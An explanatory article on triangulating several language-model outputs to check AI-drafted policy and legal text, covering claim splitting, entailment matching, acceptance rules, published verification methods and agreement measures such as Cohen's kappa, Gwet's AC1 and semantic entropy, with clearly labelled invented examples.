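# Triangulation Across Model Outputs as a Check on AI-Generated Governance Text

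## What is triangulation, and what is being checked?

Triangulation means checking a claim by comparing results that people, instruments or programs reached separately. Someone who has used a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) to draft a policy paper or summarise a law can check the text this way by putting the same question to several other models, or to the same model several times. If the answers agree, they may take that as a sign that the text is right. Whether agreement is good evidence depends on the kind of statement being checked and on how independent the answers are.

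### From surveying to social research

The word "triangulation" comes from surveying. Two observers stand at the ends of a line of known length, L, and each measures the angle between that line and a ship offshore. The two angles, α and β, fix the ship's position without anyone having to measure the distance to it directly. Its distance from the line is L × sin α × sin β / sin(α + β). If L is 1 kilometre and both angles are 60 degrees, the ship is 866 metres from the line. In 1615 the Dutch mathematician Willebrord Snell used a network of 33 triangles to measure the roughly 116 kilometres from Alkmaar to Breda, and his result was 3.5% too short.

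But two bearings usually cross somewhere even when both are wrong. If the observers' instruments share a fault, the lines still meet at a point, and nothing on the map shows that the ship is elsewhere.

Social scientists borrowed the term in the middle of the twentieth century. *Principles, Scope, and Limitations of the Methodological Triangulation* credits the psychologists Campbell and Fiske with its first use in research, in 1959, and dates the best-known definition, by the sociologist Norman Denzin, to 1970. Denzin's later encyclopedia entry, *Triangulation* (2015), lists four basic types. A sociologist studying how a housing office treats its applicants could visit in different months and talk to different people (data triangulation), or send two colleagues to watch the same interviews (investigator triangulation). She could also read the notes in light of more than one theory (theory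 triangulation), or compare what staff tell her with the office's files (methodological triangulation).

Comparing the outputs of several models most closely resembles investigator triangulation, in which several readers put the same question to the same text. *LLMs for Qualitative and Mixed-Methods Social Network Analysis* (2026) already applies the term to a design in which a language model and a human researcher analyse the same data side by side. A panel made up only of models removes the human researcher. The fit is loose because two models may have been trained on much the same text, whereas two sociologists usually differ in their training and work experience. The comparison becomes methodological triangulation only if someone also uses a method other than asking a model, such as consulting the statute.

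Denzin came to doubt that triangulation validates anything. In the 2015 entry he calls the interpretive kind an alternative to validation, a way to add depth to a study. He also reports an objection by Guba and Lincoln, two critics of the method, that it is a mistake to expect one investigator to corroborate another. *A Mixed Methods and Triangulation Model for Increasing the Accuracy of Adherence*, an article on medical trials that depend on participants' self-reports, puts the underlying dispute in surveying terms, as whether the social world contains a "fixed point" where the bearings can meet. Anyone who compares model outputs to find out whether a text is *right* assumes that it does. That assumption is safe for the wording of a statute but not for a recommendation.

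Epidemiologists, who often cannot run an experiment to find out what causes a disease, have been stricter about what counts as triangulation. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, require several approaches whose main sources of bias differ and are largely unrelated. Ideally, the biases would push the result in opposite directions, because bias would then be a poor explanation for agreement. Applying several statistical methods to one dataset does not meet their definition, because every method inherits the same measurement errors and missing variables, and matching answers are likely to be wrong in the same way.

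### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, explains that in the first stage of training, the model learns to predict each word in a large body of text from the words before it. To write an answer, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. This random draw, called sampling, is the most obvious reason that two runs of the same question can produce different answers.

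Temperature is a setting that controls how likely the model is to pick a lower-ranked token. The software divides each token's score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities, so a low temperature widens the gaps between candidates and a high one narrows them, without changing their order. Neo4j's *GenAI and GraphRAG*, a software company's teaching material, gives an example with three candidate words. At temperature 1, the most likely word has a probability of 66.5% and the least likely 9.0%; at 0.5 these become 86.7% and 1.6%, and at 2 they become 50.6% and 18.6%.

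Repeated runs can differ even at temperature 0, although the software then always takes the most likely token. In a September 2025 test described in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, engineers at the AI company gave an open model from the Qwen family the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the texts diverged further from there. The result contradicts *Temperature*, a help page from the model developer Cohere, which says that repeated runs at temperature 0 are identical.

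The texts differed because computers round numbers as they add, so the order of the additions can change the total slightly. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size, which varies with traffic, affects the order of the additions. When two tokens are nearly tied, this small difference can change which one the model picks. Once the engineers had made the calculation independent of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. Real Python, a programming tutorial site, reports that users cannot set the temperature to 0 on Anthropic models released after Claude Opus 4.6, because the interface rejects any value other than 1.0.

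The Feynman test also shows why counting different texts is a poor way to count disagreements. Queens is part of New York City, so both versions of the sentence are true.

A model's *training cutoff* is the date at which its training text ends. If a parliament amends an act after that date, the model has only the old wording unless somebody supplies the new one. One way to supply it is *retrieval*, in which a program searches a collection of documents, or the web, and puts the passages it finds into the context window, the text the model can refer to while it generates. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares that window to working memory and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text used in training. A glossary from Dartmouth College defines *hallucination* as output that is merely statistically plausible but that people present or take as fact. A model produces a made-up report title by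 the same sampling process as a real one, and the made-up title reads just as well.

### Governance text and its claims

Governance text is writing that states, summarises, classifies or recommends laws, rules and public policy. Examples include a draft policy, a summary of an act, a table that sorts public comments into "for" and "against", and a consultant's report to a ministry. An output is one answer or document that one model produces in one run. A reader can't sensibly judge a forty-page output true or false as a whole, so the unit of checking is the claim, the smallest statement that a reader can judge supported or unsupported on its own.

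Claims in governance text fall into five kinds. The examples below come from an invented memo on holiday lets, written for a city council.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A source exists | The city's university published a study of holiday lets in 2023. | The university's catalogue, or the study |
| A law says something | The Housing Act requires owners to register lets of under 30 days. | The current text of the act |
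| A document falls in a category | This resident's letter opposes a cap on lets. | The letter, read against a written definition of "opposes" |
| A policy will have an effect | A cap of 90 nights a year would lower rents. | Nothing yet; later, rents here and in cities without a cap |
| A policy should be adopted | The council should adopt the cap. | No record or measurement |

A claim can be checked if someone can compare it with something other than another opinion. Claims that a source exists clearly qualify, though some official reports have still included invented citations. Claims about the wording of a law also qualify, but how that wording applies may be unsettled. For example, whether the word "dwelling" in an act covers a houseboat may be open until a court rules on it. The direct test for claims about a source's existence or a law's wording is a primary-source check, which means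 opening the law, paper or record the claim relies on and reading whether it supports the claim. This takes a few minutes per claim if the document is to hand, but a long report may contain hundreds of claims, so people look for a quicker way by comparing outputs.

Category claims can be checked only as far as the category is clearly defined. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), two people independently marked descriptions of rituals for various kinds of synchrony. Their agreement on whether participants sang together reached 0.92 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, but it stayed below 0.40 on some other features. This evidence comes from outside governance, but the same problem applies to public comments.

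The problem is worse with a larger codebook. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had three trained people and five models sort 2,560 messages from teachers under a scheme of 72 codes. On the messages that all three people coded, two of them shared about half (0.52) of the codes that either had used. The models' overlap with the people was only 0.30, which would normally count against the models. But an education researcher who compared pairs of human and machine codings blind preferred the human one 51.5% of the time and the machine one 48.5%, a difference well within chance. When categories are this open to interpretation, a mismatch with a human coder does not show that the model is wrong.

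A reader can immediately check whether the study behind the memo's forecast that a cap would lower rents exists and, separately, whether it found what the memo reports. But no one can look up on the day the council votes whether the forecast is true. Even afterwards, someone has to estimate what rents would have been without the cap.

A recommendation rests on factual claims and on a judgement about what matters more, such as tenants' rents or owners' income. If ten models agree that the council should adopt the rent cap, that shows only what the models recommend, because a recommendation has no fixed point for triangulation to locate. A reader can still pick out its factual premises and check them one by one.

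### Three kinds of panel

The set of models or runs whose outputs someone compares is a panel, and it can take three forms.

The easiest panel to set up consists of repeated runs, in which one model answers the same question several times. It exposes errors caused by random variation. If a model gives the registration limit as 30 days in three runs and 60 in two, its answer is unsettled. Liu and colleagues ran four of their models a second time under identical conditions, with randomness turned down as far as the providers allowed, and the codings matched exactly for between 71.1% and 99.2% of messages, depending on the model. Such agreement measures only stability, because a model that has the limit wrong for a systematic reason will be wrong in every run. By the standard of Lawlor and colleagues, repeated runs resemble the reanalysis of one dataset and would not count as triangulation.

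A user can also keep the same model and vary the prompt. For example, the user might ask whether owners must register lets of under 30 days, then ask whether they may offer such lets without registering. Answering "yes" to both is a contradiction, which shows that the answer depends on the phrasing. The user can also change the order of the documents supplied or the language of the question. But every answer comes from the same training, so an error about the act that the model learned in training can persist however the question is reworded.

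A panel of different models is the most likely to make different mistakes, because the models can vary in developer, training and access to documents. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* compares seven models in all 21 possible pairs. Perplexity Sonar, which retrieves documents before it answers, agreed least with the others (kappa 0.109 to 0.156), and the paper suggests retrieval as the likely reason. Low agreement alone does not show whether Sonar or the other six had the better reading.

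Researchers can also use panels to check for bias towards a developer's own products. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) studies how sixty models behave when a user pushes them. It uses six models to label the transcripts, two each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which are also among the developers studied. The author rebuilt the panel's consensus three times, each time without one developer's models, and every difference between developers remained. This is decent evidence that no single company's models produced the findings, though the test would not catch a mistake common to all three companies' models.

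### Independence

Agreement between outputs is strongest as evidence when the outputs are independent, meaning that once it is fixed whether a claim is true, knowing one output's verdict does not help predict another's. Two competent readers of a statute will agree most of the time simply because both are right, and this does not make them dependent. Their agreement becomes weaker evidence when they tend to make the same mistakes.

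Suppose a traveller's train leaves at 9.25, but two colleagues have each told her 9.40. If one misread the station board and the other misheard an announcement, their errors were independent, and it was a remarkable coincidence that both arrived at 9.40. If both read the same out-of-date timetable on the office wall, their agreement was no coincidence, and asking the second colleague added nothing to what the first had said. Neither colleague lied in either case, and they could have agreed without ever speaking to each other. The traveller can't tell from the two answers alone which case she is in, because the answers are the same in both.

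A shared error is a false claim on which two or more outputs agree. Keeping the runs separate does not prevent shared errors. Liu and colleagues sent each message to a model in a separate request, which, they write, "ensured the independence of the coding results". This stopped each answer from influencing the next, but it could not remove a mistake already present in one model or in all five.

The three human coders in that study had the same problem. They worked separately, but only after three rounds of calibration in which they discussed borderline cases and settled on a common protocol. For several codes, they then agreed on a reading that the blind verifier rejected in favour of the models' reading, though the verifier was a single expert.

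## How are several models' outputs compared, step by step?

A full comparison has seven steps. Someone fixes the question and the sources the models may use, collects outputs in separate sessions, and splits each output into claims. They then match claims across outputs, mark each claim as supported, contradicted or absent, apply a rule for accepting claims, and send the rest to a person. Most published methods automate some of these steps and leave out others.

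A constructed example shows what each step involves. An official asks a language model for a paragraph on the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, and gets this:

> The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties for high-risk AI systems begin on 2 August 2026. Lindqvist and Moreau estimate the cost of compliance in their 2024 paper "Small Providers under the AI Act". The Commission should publish a shorter compliance guide for small firms.

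General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants. The paragraph contains four claims: a maximum fine, a starting date, a cited paper and a recommendation. The official wants to check them with three other models, A, B and C. The scene and the models' answers are made up, and the example leaves open for now which claims are true.

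### Fixing the question and collecting outputs

"What are the fines under the AI Act?" would be a poor question, because the act sets different maximum fines for different breaches, so two models could give different figures and both be right. A better question names the kind of company, the authority that imposes the fine, and the date for which the answer should be correct.

The official also has to decide which sources the models may use. If model A searches the web while B and C rely on what they learned in training, their answers may differ only because their sources differ. Giving all three the same document removes that difference, but the comparison then tests how well the models read the document. If the document is out of date, all three are likely to repeat its mistakes. In this example, the models get no documents.

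Each model should answer in a new session, so that no other model's answer is in its context window. If a second model is given the draft and asked whether it is right, its output is a reaction to the first model's. *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (Goel, Schwartz and Qi, 2025) describes a stricter routine from Amazon Web Services. For each new output, a program picks a model at random and one of several versions of the prompt, such as a rephrasing or a request to reason step by step.

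About five outputs are usually enough when they all come from one model. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) drew ten extra samples from each of five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on biographies and on topics in science and geography. Error detection barely improved after the fifth sample.

The official should also record each model's exact version and the date. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. Nobody had logged the versions, so Ding had to repeat part of the test to help rule out an unnoticed model update as the cause of the results.

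### Splitting outputs into claims

A sentence can be partly right and partly wrong. In the biographies that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for Bouchard and colleagues, 72.3% of the claims were correct, but only 46.2% of the sentences were. Judging a whole output at once misses more errors. When Goel and colleagues had a model do that, it caught 31.6% of the outputs that contained errors, compared with 53.2% when it went sentence by sentence.

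A language model usually splits the text, and it can drop a condition that a legal statement depends on. Suppose it splits the example's first sentence into "The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover" and "The maximum fine is €15 million", leaving out "whichever is higher". For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million under the original sentence but €15 million under the second fragment. The panel would then be judging a claim that isn't in the draft.

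*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) stores a statement as a core fact with separate qualifiers attached. Its example is a population figure for France that holds for 2026 and excludes the overseas departments. A checker can then mark the year as wrong without rejecting the whole statement. More simply, a prompt printed in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) instructs the model to look for relationships such as "if X, then Y" before splitting anything, and to keep all numbers, times, places and negations.

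An extracted claim can lose its context even when every word of it is accurate. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a podcast on electric vehicles in which John Smith defends government regulations. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete but omits the topic of electric vehicles, so a checker might find that he opposes regulation of healthcare and mark the claim false, although nothing in the original sentence was wrong.

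Metropolitansky and Larson of Microsoft used GPT-4o to run four methods of splitting text into claims on 396 answers from the company's Copilot assistant. With the weakest method, only 89.1% of the extracted claims followed from the source text, so about one in nine was invented or distorted. Two methods reached 99%. One of them, VeriScore, did so partly by omitting material. Its claims covered only 56.1% of the checkable details in the text, compared with 87.6% for Claimify, which Metropolitansky and Larson developed. Tests of a splitting method should therefore measure what it omits as well as what it adds, because nobody will check a claim that was never extracted.

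Splitting a text into claims may leave out the error itself. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a benchmark on Canadian case law, uses a splitting prompt whose first worked example is the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." The sample answer is "Charles Babbage was a mathematician and philosopher." Babbage was English and not a food critic, so the split removes both mistakes and leaves a claim that any panel would accept. Although it seems an odd example for legal work, it is deliberately there to illustrate low coverage.

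The choice of splitting model also matters. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims in peer reviews, compared a small open model, Qwen3-4B, with OpenAI's larger o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. Qwen3-4B scored 0.707 out of 1, against 0.895 for o4-mini and 0.915 for GPT-5-mini, mostly because it missed more claims.

Some sentences should not go to the panel. Claimify first removes text that nobody could verify and sets aside sentences that readers could reasonably read in two ways. Metropolitansky and Larson cite the bullet point "Investing in renewable energy sources", which could be advice or a description of what a company has done, depending on the line above the list. Policy papers contain many such lists. Claimify would also remove the recommendation in the AI Act paragraph, but the official leaves it in so the example can show what happens to it.

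Not every sentence needs to be split. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger tested short, complex claims for which the evidence was already available. With their main model, Qwen3.5-397B, checking each claim whole scored 86.2 out of 100, while the three splitting methods scored between 81.1 and 85.9. Splitting was often too strict, because one doubtful fragment was enough to reject the whole claim. It is often better to check a sentence from a statute whole, provided the verdict records which part is in doubt.

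### Matching claims and marking them

The next step is to check whether another output makes the same claim in different words. The usual test is entailment, where one text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The duties begin on 2 August 2026" entails "The duties begin in August 2026", but the second does not entail the first, so an output that gives only the month does not fully support the draft's date. Simple measures of similarity are a poor substitute because "the duty applies to small firms" and "the duty does not apply to small firms" share nearly all their words but contradict each other.

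Comparing every claim with every other claim soon takes a lot of computation. Bouchard and colleagues calculate that checking an output with 25 claims against ten others of the same length would need 10 × 25 × 25 = 6,250 comparisons. They instead tested whether each of the other outputs, taken as a whole, entailed each claim, which takes 250 comparisons in the same example. In every combination of model and dataset, this method scored within 0.01 of the best one they tried, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They never ran the full claim-by-claim version because of the computation it required. Even the best scores, between 0.67 and 0.80, meant that many false claims were ranked above true ones.

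Turning each claim into a question and asking the model again worked less well. A program might turn "Katherine Ryan was an actor" into "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" She is also a comedian and a writer, so a different answer need not contradict the claim. The same problem would arise with "Who can impose fines under the AI Act?", since more than one authority can.

A model can misjudge whether two claims match. In *Peerify*, a model decided whether two claims meant the same thing, and human auditors agreed with it 89.3% of the time. At that rate, matching errors account for some of the apparent agreement and disagreement between outputs.

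Each claim then gets one of three marks for each output: supported if the output entails it, contradicted if the two cannot both be true, and absent if the output doesn't settle the matter. "Supported" here means only that another output makes the same claim. The official's three models give these results:

| Claim in the draft | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine: 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Supported | Supported | Contradicted: 7% or €35 million |
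| High-risk duties begin on 2 August 2026 | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Lindqvist and Moreau's 2024 paper | Absent | Supported | Absent |
| The Commission should publish a shorter guide | Supported | Supported | Supported |

The official should keep these marks separate for as long as possible, because averaging them can hide a disagreement. Goel and colleagues score support as 0, absence as 0.5 and contradiction as 1, then take a weighted average. If all outputs count equally, a claim that four outputs fail to mention scores 0.5, and so does a claim that two outputs support and two contradict. The first claim may be a detail too minor for the other outputs to include, while the second is a fact on which the outputs conflict.

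### Accepting claims or sending them to a person

An acceptance rule sets how much support a claim needs. If the official requires support from all three models, the starting date and the recommendation pass, and the fine and the paper go to a person. If two models are enough, the fine also passes. Under either rule, a claim can pass without being checked against the act.

Agreement thresholds that sound strict can let through many errors. In Ding's data, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its 50 runs on 77% of the cases from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement cases. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to reason step by step, it was wrong in 28% of the cases that met the same threshold. These are hard questions and models from 2025, so the percentages don't carry over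 to a question about the AI Act. They do show that the error rate at 80% agreement can vary widely, so anyone who sets a threshold needs to test it on similar questions with known answers.

A rule that deletes doubtful claims also deletes true ones. When Bouchard and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographical claims, accuracy rose from 72% to about 90%, but for every 100 original claims, this removed roughly 27 true ones along with 23 false ones. In a summary of a law, the lost claims could include an exemption that only one output mentioned. The risk of losing true claims is the main reason to send doubtful ones to a person instead of deleting them.

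That person needs the conflicting answers and the source, because someone who sees only a two-to-one vote may side with the majority. To check the fine, the official should open the act and read the article on general-purpose models. To check the paper, they should look for it in a library catalogue or on the journal's website. The recommendation has no source to open, so the comparison has reduced the primary-source checks from three to two. These are the right two only if the date is correct.

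### Four methods that use these steps

*Majority voting over samples*, or self-consistency, dates from a 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues. The user asks one model the same question several times, reduces each output to a short final answer, and keeps the most frequent answer. If seven of ten runs give the fine as 3% and three give it as 7%, the method returns 3%. The method doesn't require splitting or matching, because the answers are short enough to count.

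Voting doesn't always help much. Goel and colleagues tested it on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, where voting raised Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy from 71.7% to 73.2%, or about three questions. Llama 4 Maverick got about one more question wrong. When the votes came from several models, Llama got 11 more questions right and Claude got one fewer, which suggests that a mixed panel mainly helps its weaker members.

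Long texts cannot be put to a vote directly because no two are identical. *Sample, Align, Synthesize* (Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues, 2025) extends voting to them by lining up several outputs word by word, with an algorithm that biologists use to compare protein sequences. A second model decides whether passages that differ in wording mean the same thing. The program then combines the content that appears in a large enough share of the outputs into a new text. On biographies and similar descriptions, this improved factual precision by up to 31% over an average output. Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues recommend the method where statements are largely independent of one another, which is true of many biographies but not of a statute in which one section limits another.

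*SelfCheckGPT*, which Manakul and colleagues also published in 2023, starts from a finished text. The user has the same model answer the original prompt several more times, and a program checks each sentence of the first text against the new outputs. Sentences that the new outputs contradict or do not repeat get a high suspicion score. The method needs no reference documents, but *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, notes that it fails when a model is overconfident about a false claim. Newer versions, including those that Bouchard and colleagues tested, compare claims instead of sentences, using entailment. A related measure, semantic entropy, groups answers by meaning and calculates how widely they are spread.

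*Cross-model checking* replaces some or all of the repeated runs with outputs from other models. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) traces the idea to a 2023 paper by Zhang and colleagues and describes the simplest case, in which one extra model acts as a verifier. If the two models clearly disagree, at least one of them is probably wrong. The paper computes a weighted average by adding (1 − λ) times the inconsistency within the first model to λ times its inconsistency with the second. Setting λ to 0 gives an ordinary self-check, and setting it to 1 uses only the comparison with the second model.

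The best available comparison of the two methods shows a modest difference. Goel and colleagues tested them on 847 questions with answers that people had already checked for errors. SelfCheckGPT found 54.1% of the false sentences, and 41.2% of the sentences it flagged were in fact false. The cross-model method found 53.1%, and 45.8% of its flags were correct, so it raised fewer false alarms but caught no more errors. Both methods missed almost half of the false sentences. A single GPT-4 judge that read each sentence without seeing other outputs found only 24.4%, which suggests that most of the improvement came from comparing several outputs and relatively little from using several models. These were general questions, and the result may differ for legal ones.

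In a *panel of model judges*, each model reads the draft, sometimes with evidence or a list of criteria, and gives a verdict, and a program counts the votes. Zheng and colleagues popularised the single model judge in 2023, and Verga and colleagues followed with panels in 2024. The six models that labelled transcripts in *Conduct Under Pressure* formed a panel of this kind. A judge sees the draft's claim, whereas a model in a cross-model check answers the original question without seeing the draft. Judging takes less work because it avoids matching, but a plausible draft may sway every judge in the same direction. Later designs let judges debate before they vote, or give them different jobs.

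### A pipeline for 694 policy documents

*Wording Matters* (Mehreen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) divides up the jobs in a study of what 101 American universities tell students about using generative AI. The team collected 694 policies and guidance documents, and two researchers read 150 of them by hand. From these they derived nine recurring rules, such as "check with your instructor before using AI tools", and 432 labelled examples.

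Five AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many steps, then labelled the whole collection. Three annotating agents separately read all the documents, extracted every passage that expressed one of the nine rules, and gave a reason for each label. A verifying agent checked that each passage appeared in the document and that the label fitted. If either check failed, the annotating agent had to redo the work. Once all three sets had passed, an adjudicating agent compared them and settled the differences.

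Under its instructions, the adjudicator could not decide by majority vote. It had to go back to the original text and the annotators' reasons, and to treat a passage that only one annotator had found as "a potential omission, not an automatic exclusion". This protects the rare correct finding that a consensus threshold would discard.

The agents extracted 11,017 passages from 674 of the documents and found nothing relevant in the other 20. The three annotators disagreed about 3,480 passages, or 31.6%, even though the same verifier had already approved all their work. A person reviewing every dispute at two minutes each would have needed 116 hours, so the adjudicating agent decided them all.

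One researcher then checked 320 passages, which carried 342 labels, and confirmed 331 of them (96.8%). The other 11 did not apply, and in three cases a label was missing. The researcher chose passages to cover all nine rules and all 18 types of university office, so the sample was not random and the percentage isn't a direct estimate for the whole collection. It may be slightly low, since the agents did best on the most common rule. But the researcher saw each label and the adjudicator's reason for it, which makes it easier to accept a doubtful decision. By contrast, the expert in the study of teachers' messages compared the human and machine codings blind.

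All five agents ran on the same model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with the same definitions and examples, so the three annotators were repeated runs of one model. The spot check is good evidence that the pipeline's labels are mostly right, but it could not find passages that all three annotators had missed, because the researcher looked only at passages the agents had extracted. Mehreen and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that using several agents reduced such omissions. That is plausible for random slips, but less so for rules phrased in a way the model regularly overlooks. Someone would have had to read a sample of complete documents to find out, which the researchers considered too expensive.

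## How is agreement between outputs measured?

The three annotating agents in the university-policy study disagreed about 31.6% of the passages they extracted, so their raw agreement, the share of items on which the outputs match, was 68.4%. Raw agreement is easy to calculate, but some matches happen by chance. The number of chance matches depends on how many verdicts are possible and how common each one is. Several coefficients correct for chance, but they can give almost opposite impressions of the same verdicts when a report is mostly right.

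### Verdicts on a list of claims

Suppose two models judge the same 100 claims from a draft report and mark each one as supported or unsupported. The counts are invented:

| | Model B: supported | Model B: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A: supported** | 90 | 4 |
| **Model A: unsupported** | 4 | 2 |

The models match on 92 claims, so raw agreement is 0.92. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for language research, James (2026) calls raw agreement a useful baseline but warns that it can overstate reliability, especially when one category is much more common than the others.

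Most corrections for luck take the same form:

coefficient = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. The coefficients differ mainly in how they estimate Pₑ. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), which studies whether models' answers match their own evaluations, sets Pₑ at 1/2 for tests with two possible verdicts, as if each verdict were a coin toss. In the example, this gives (0.92 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.84.

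*Cohen's kappa*, which applies when two raters judge the same items, calculates chance agreement from how often each rater gives each verdict, rather than assuming that both verdicts are equally likely. If both models assigned their 94 "supported" verdicts out of 100 at random, they would both mark 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36% of claims as supported and 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36% as unsupported. Pₑ is therefore 0.8872, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) = 0.29.

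*Fleiss' kappa* extends the idea to larger panels, provided every claim gets the same number of verdicts. For each claim, it calculates the share of model pairs that agree. In the AI Act example, models A and B agreed on the maximum fine but model C differed, so one pair out of three agrees and the claim scores 1/3. Pₒ is the average of these scores over all claims, and Pₑ is calculated from the panel's pooled verdicts.

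*Krippendorff's alpha* suits panels with missing verdicts, or with verdicts on a scale such as "supported", "partly supported" and "unsupported", where adjacent verdicts should count as a smaller disagreement than opposite ones. The formula is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Anyone who uses it on model outputs has to decide whether a claim that one output never mentions is a missing verdict or a separate kind of verdict, because the two choices give different scores.

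*Gwet's AC1* is meant for data in which one verdict dominates. It uses kappa's formula with a different chance term. For two verdicts, Pₑ = 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "supported" verdicts across the models. For q possible verdicts, Pₑ is the sum of π(1 − π) over all verdicts, divided by q − 1. Here π is 0.94, so Pₑ is 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.1128, and AC1 is (0.92 − 0.1128) / (1 − 0.1128) = 0.91. AC1 assumes that raters guess only on difficult items, and that a lopsided set of verdicts is a sign that few items were difficult.

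The last column below shows what happens if the models still match on 92 claims, but 46 of the matches are "supported" and 46 are "unsupported".

| Measure | When it applies | 90 and 2 matches | 46 and 46 matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Any panel, as a first look | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Cohen's kappa | Two models, same claims | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Fleiss' kappa | Two or more models, no missing verdicts | 0.29 | 0.84 |
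| Krippendorff's alpha | Missing verdicts or a graded scale | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Gwet's AC1 | One verdict dominates | 0.91 | 0.84 |

### When one verdict dominates

When verdicts are evenly divided, every chance-corrected coefficient is 0.84. The coefficients differ only when most claims get the same verdict, as normally happens when someone checks a competent report.

Kappa drops because random marking at those rates would produce about 89 matches out of 100. By judging the claims well, the models could have added about 11 more, but they added only 3. James calls this the "κ paradox", in which kappa can be low although observed agreement is high. The estimate is also imprecise. The usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval from about −0.07 to 0.65, and kappa would rise from 0.29 to 0.42 if one model changed a single disputed verdict from "supported" to "unsupported". James recommends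 publishing a confidence interval with any coefficient, and this example supports doing so.

AC1 has the opposite weakness. Two models that each marked 94 claims as supported at random would match on 88.72% of claims on average. Their kappa would be 0, as it should be, but their AC1 would be 0.87. The 0.91 in the example is therefore little better than random marking would produce.

On Landis and Koch's widely used 1977 scale, the kappa of 0.29 would be "fair" and the AC1 of 0.91 "almost perfect". Either coefficient alone therefore gives readers very little information, and a report would do better to print the four counts. The counts show that the models flagged ten claims between them but agreed on only two. This matters more than any coefficient to someone looking for errors, since the 90 claims that both models passed will probably get no further attention.

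### Comparing texts instead of verdicts

Two out of ten is an example of *Jaccard overlap*, which divides the number of items in both sets by the number in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Jaccard overlap compares sets, which can contain flagged claims, codes, themes or words. The 0.52 agreement between two people who coded the teachers' messages was a Jaccard overlap. The measure works well when everyone chooses from the same fixed list. On free text, it counts the same content as different when the wording differs.

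If one model writes "Owners must register lets of under 30 days" and another writes "Owners must register lets of under 90 days", the sentences share seven of their nine distinct words and score 0.78, although they state different laws. If the second model instead writes "Registration is compulsory for lets shorter than thirty days", the meaning is practically the same, but the sentences share only "lets" and "days" and score 0.13. Lists of themes from public comments have the same problem, because "rents" and "housing costs" count as different entries until someone merges them.

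More sophisticated tools can still make both mistakes. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) tested several on sets of 1,000 pairs of answers to factual questions. A general sentence encoder, which turns sentences into lists of numbers and compares them, gave an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs in which one answer was correct and the other had its key fact changed. Models trained to recognise entailment made the opposite mistake. They gave an average of only 0.29 to pairs such as "It is Paris" and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris", because the longer answer contains more than the shorter one.

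Hoche and colleagues then trained an encoder that reads the question along with each answer, so that it compares only the fact the question asks for. Using it in existing methods improved the detection of wrong answers in 120 of 126 settings. The best version scored 0.76 on average, compared with 0.68 for the strongest earlier method and 0.5 for chance. The comparison still isn't reliable, and a statute with exceptions is harder to compare than the name of a capital.

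### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, computed semantic entropy, the spread of answers across different meanings, from ten answers to each question. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. Where the program has no access to the model's token probabilities, it takes p for each group as that group's share of the answers and computes

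H = −Σ p log₂ p

If ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1, the three terms are 0.36, 0.46 and 0.33, and the semantic entropy is about 1.16 bits. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0 bits, and ten with different meanings give 3.32. Two groups of five give 1 bit, less than the 7–2–1 split, even though the 7–2–1 split has a clear majority. Semantic entropy rises with both the number of different meanings and how evenly the answers are divided among them, so it can't replace a count of the outputs that support the leading answer.

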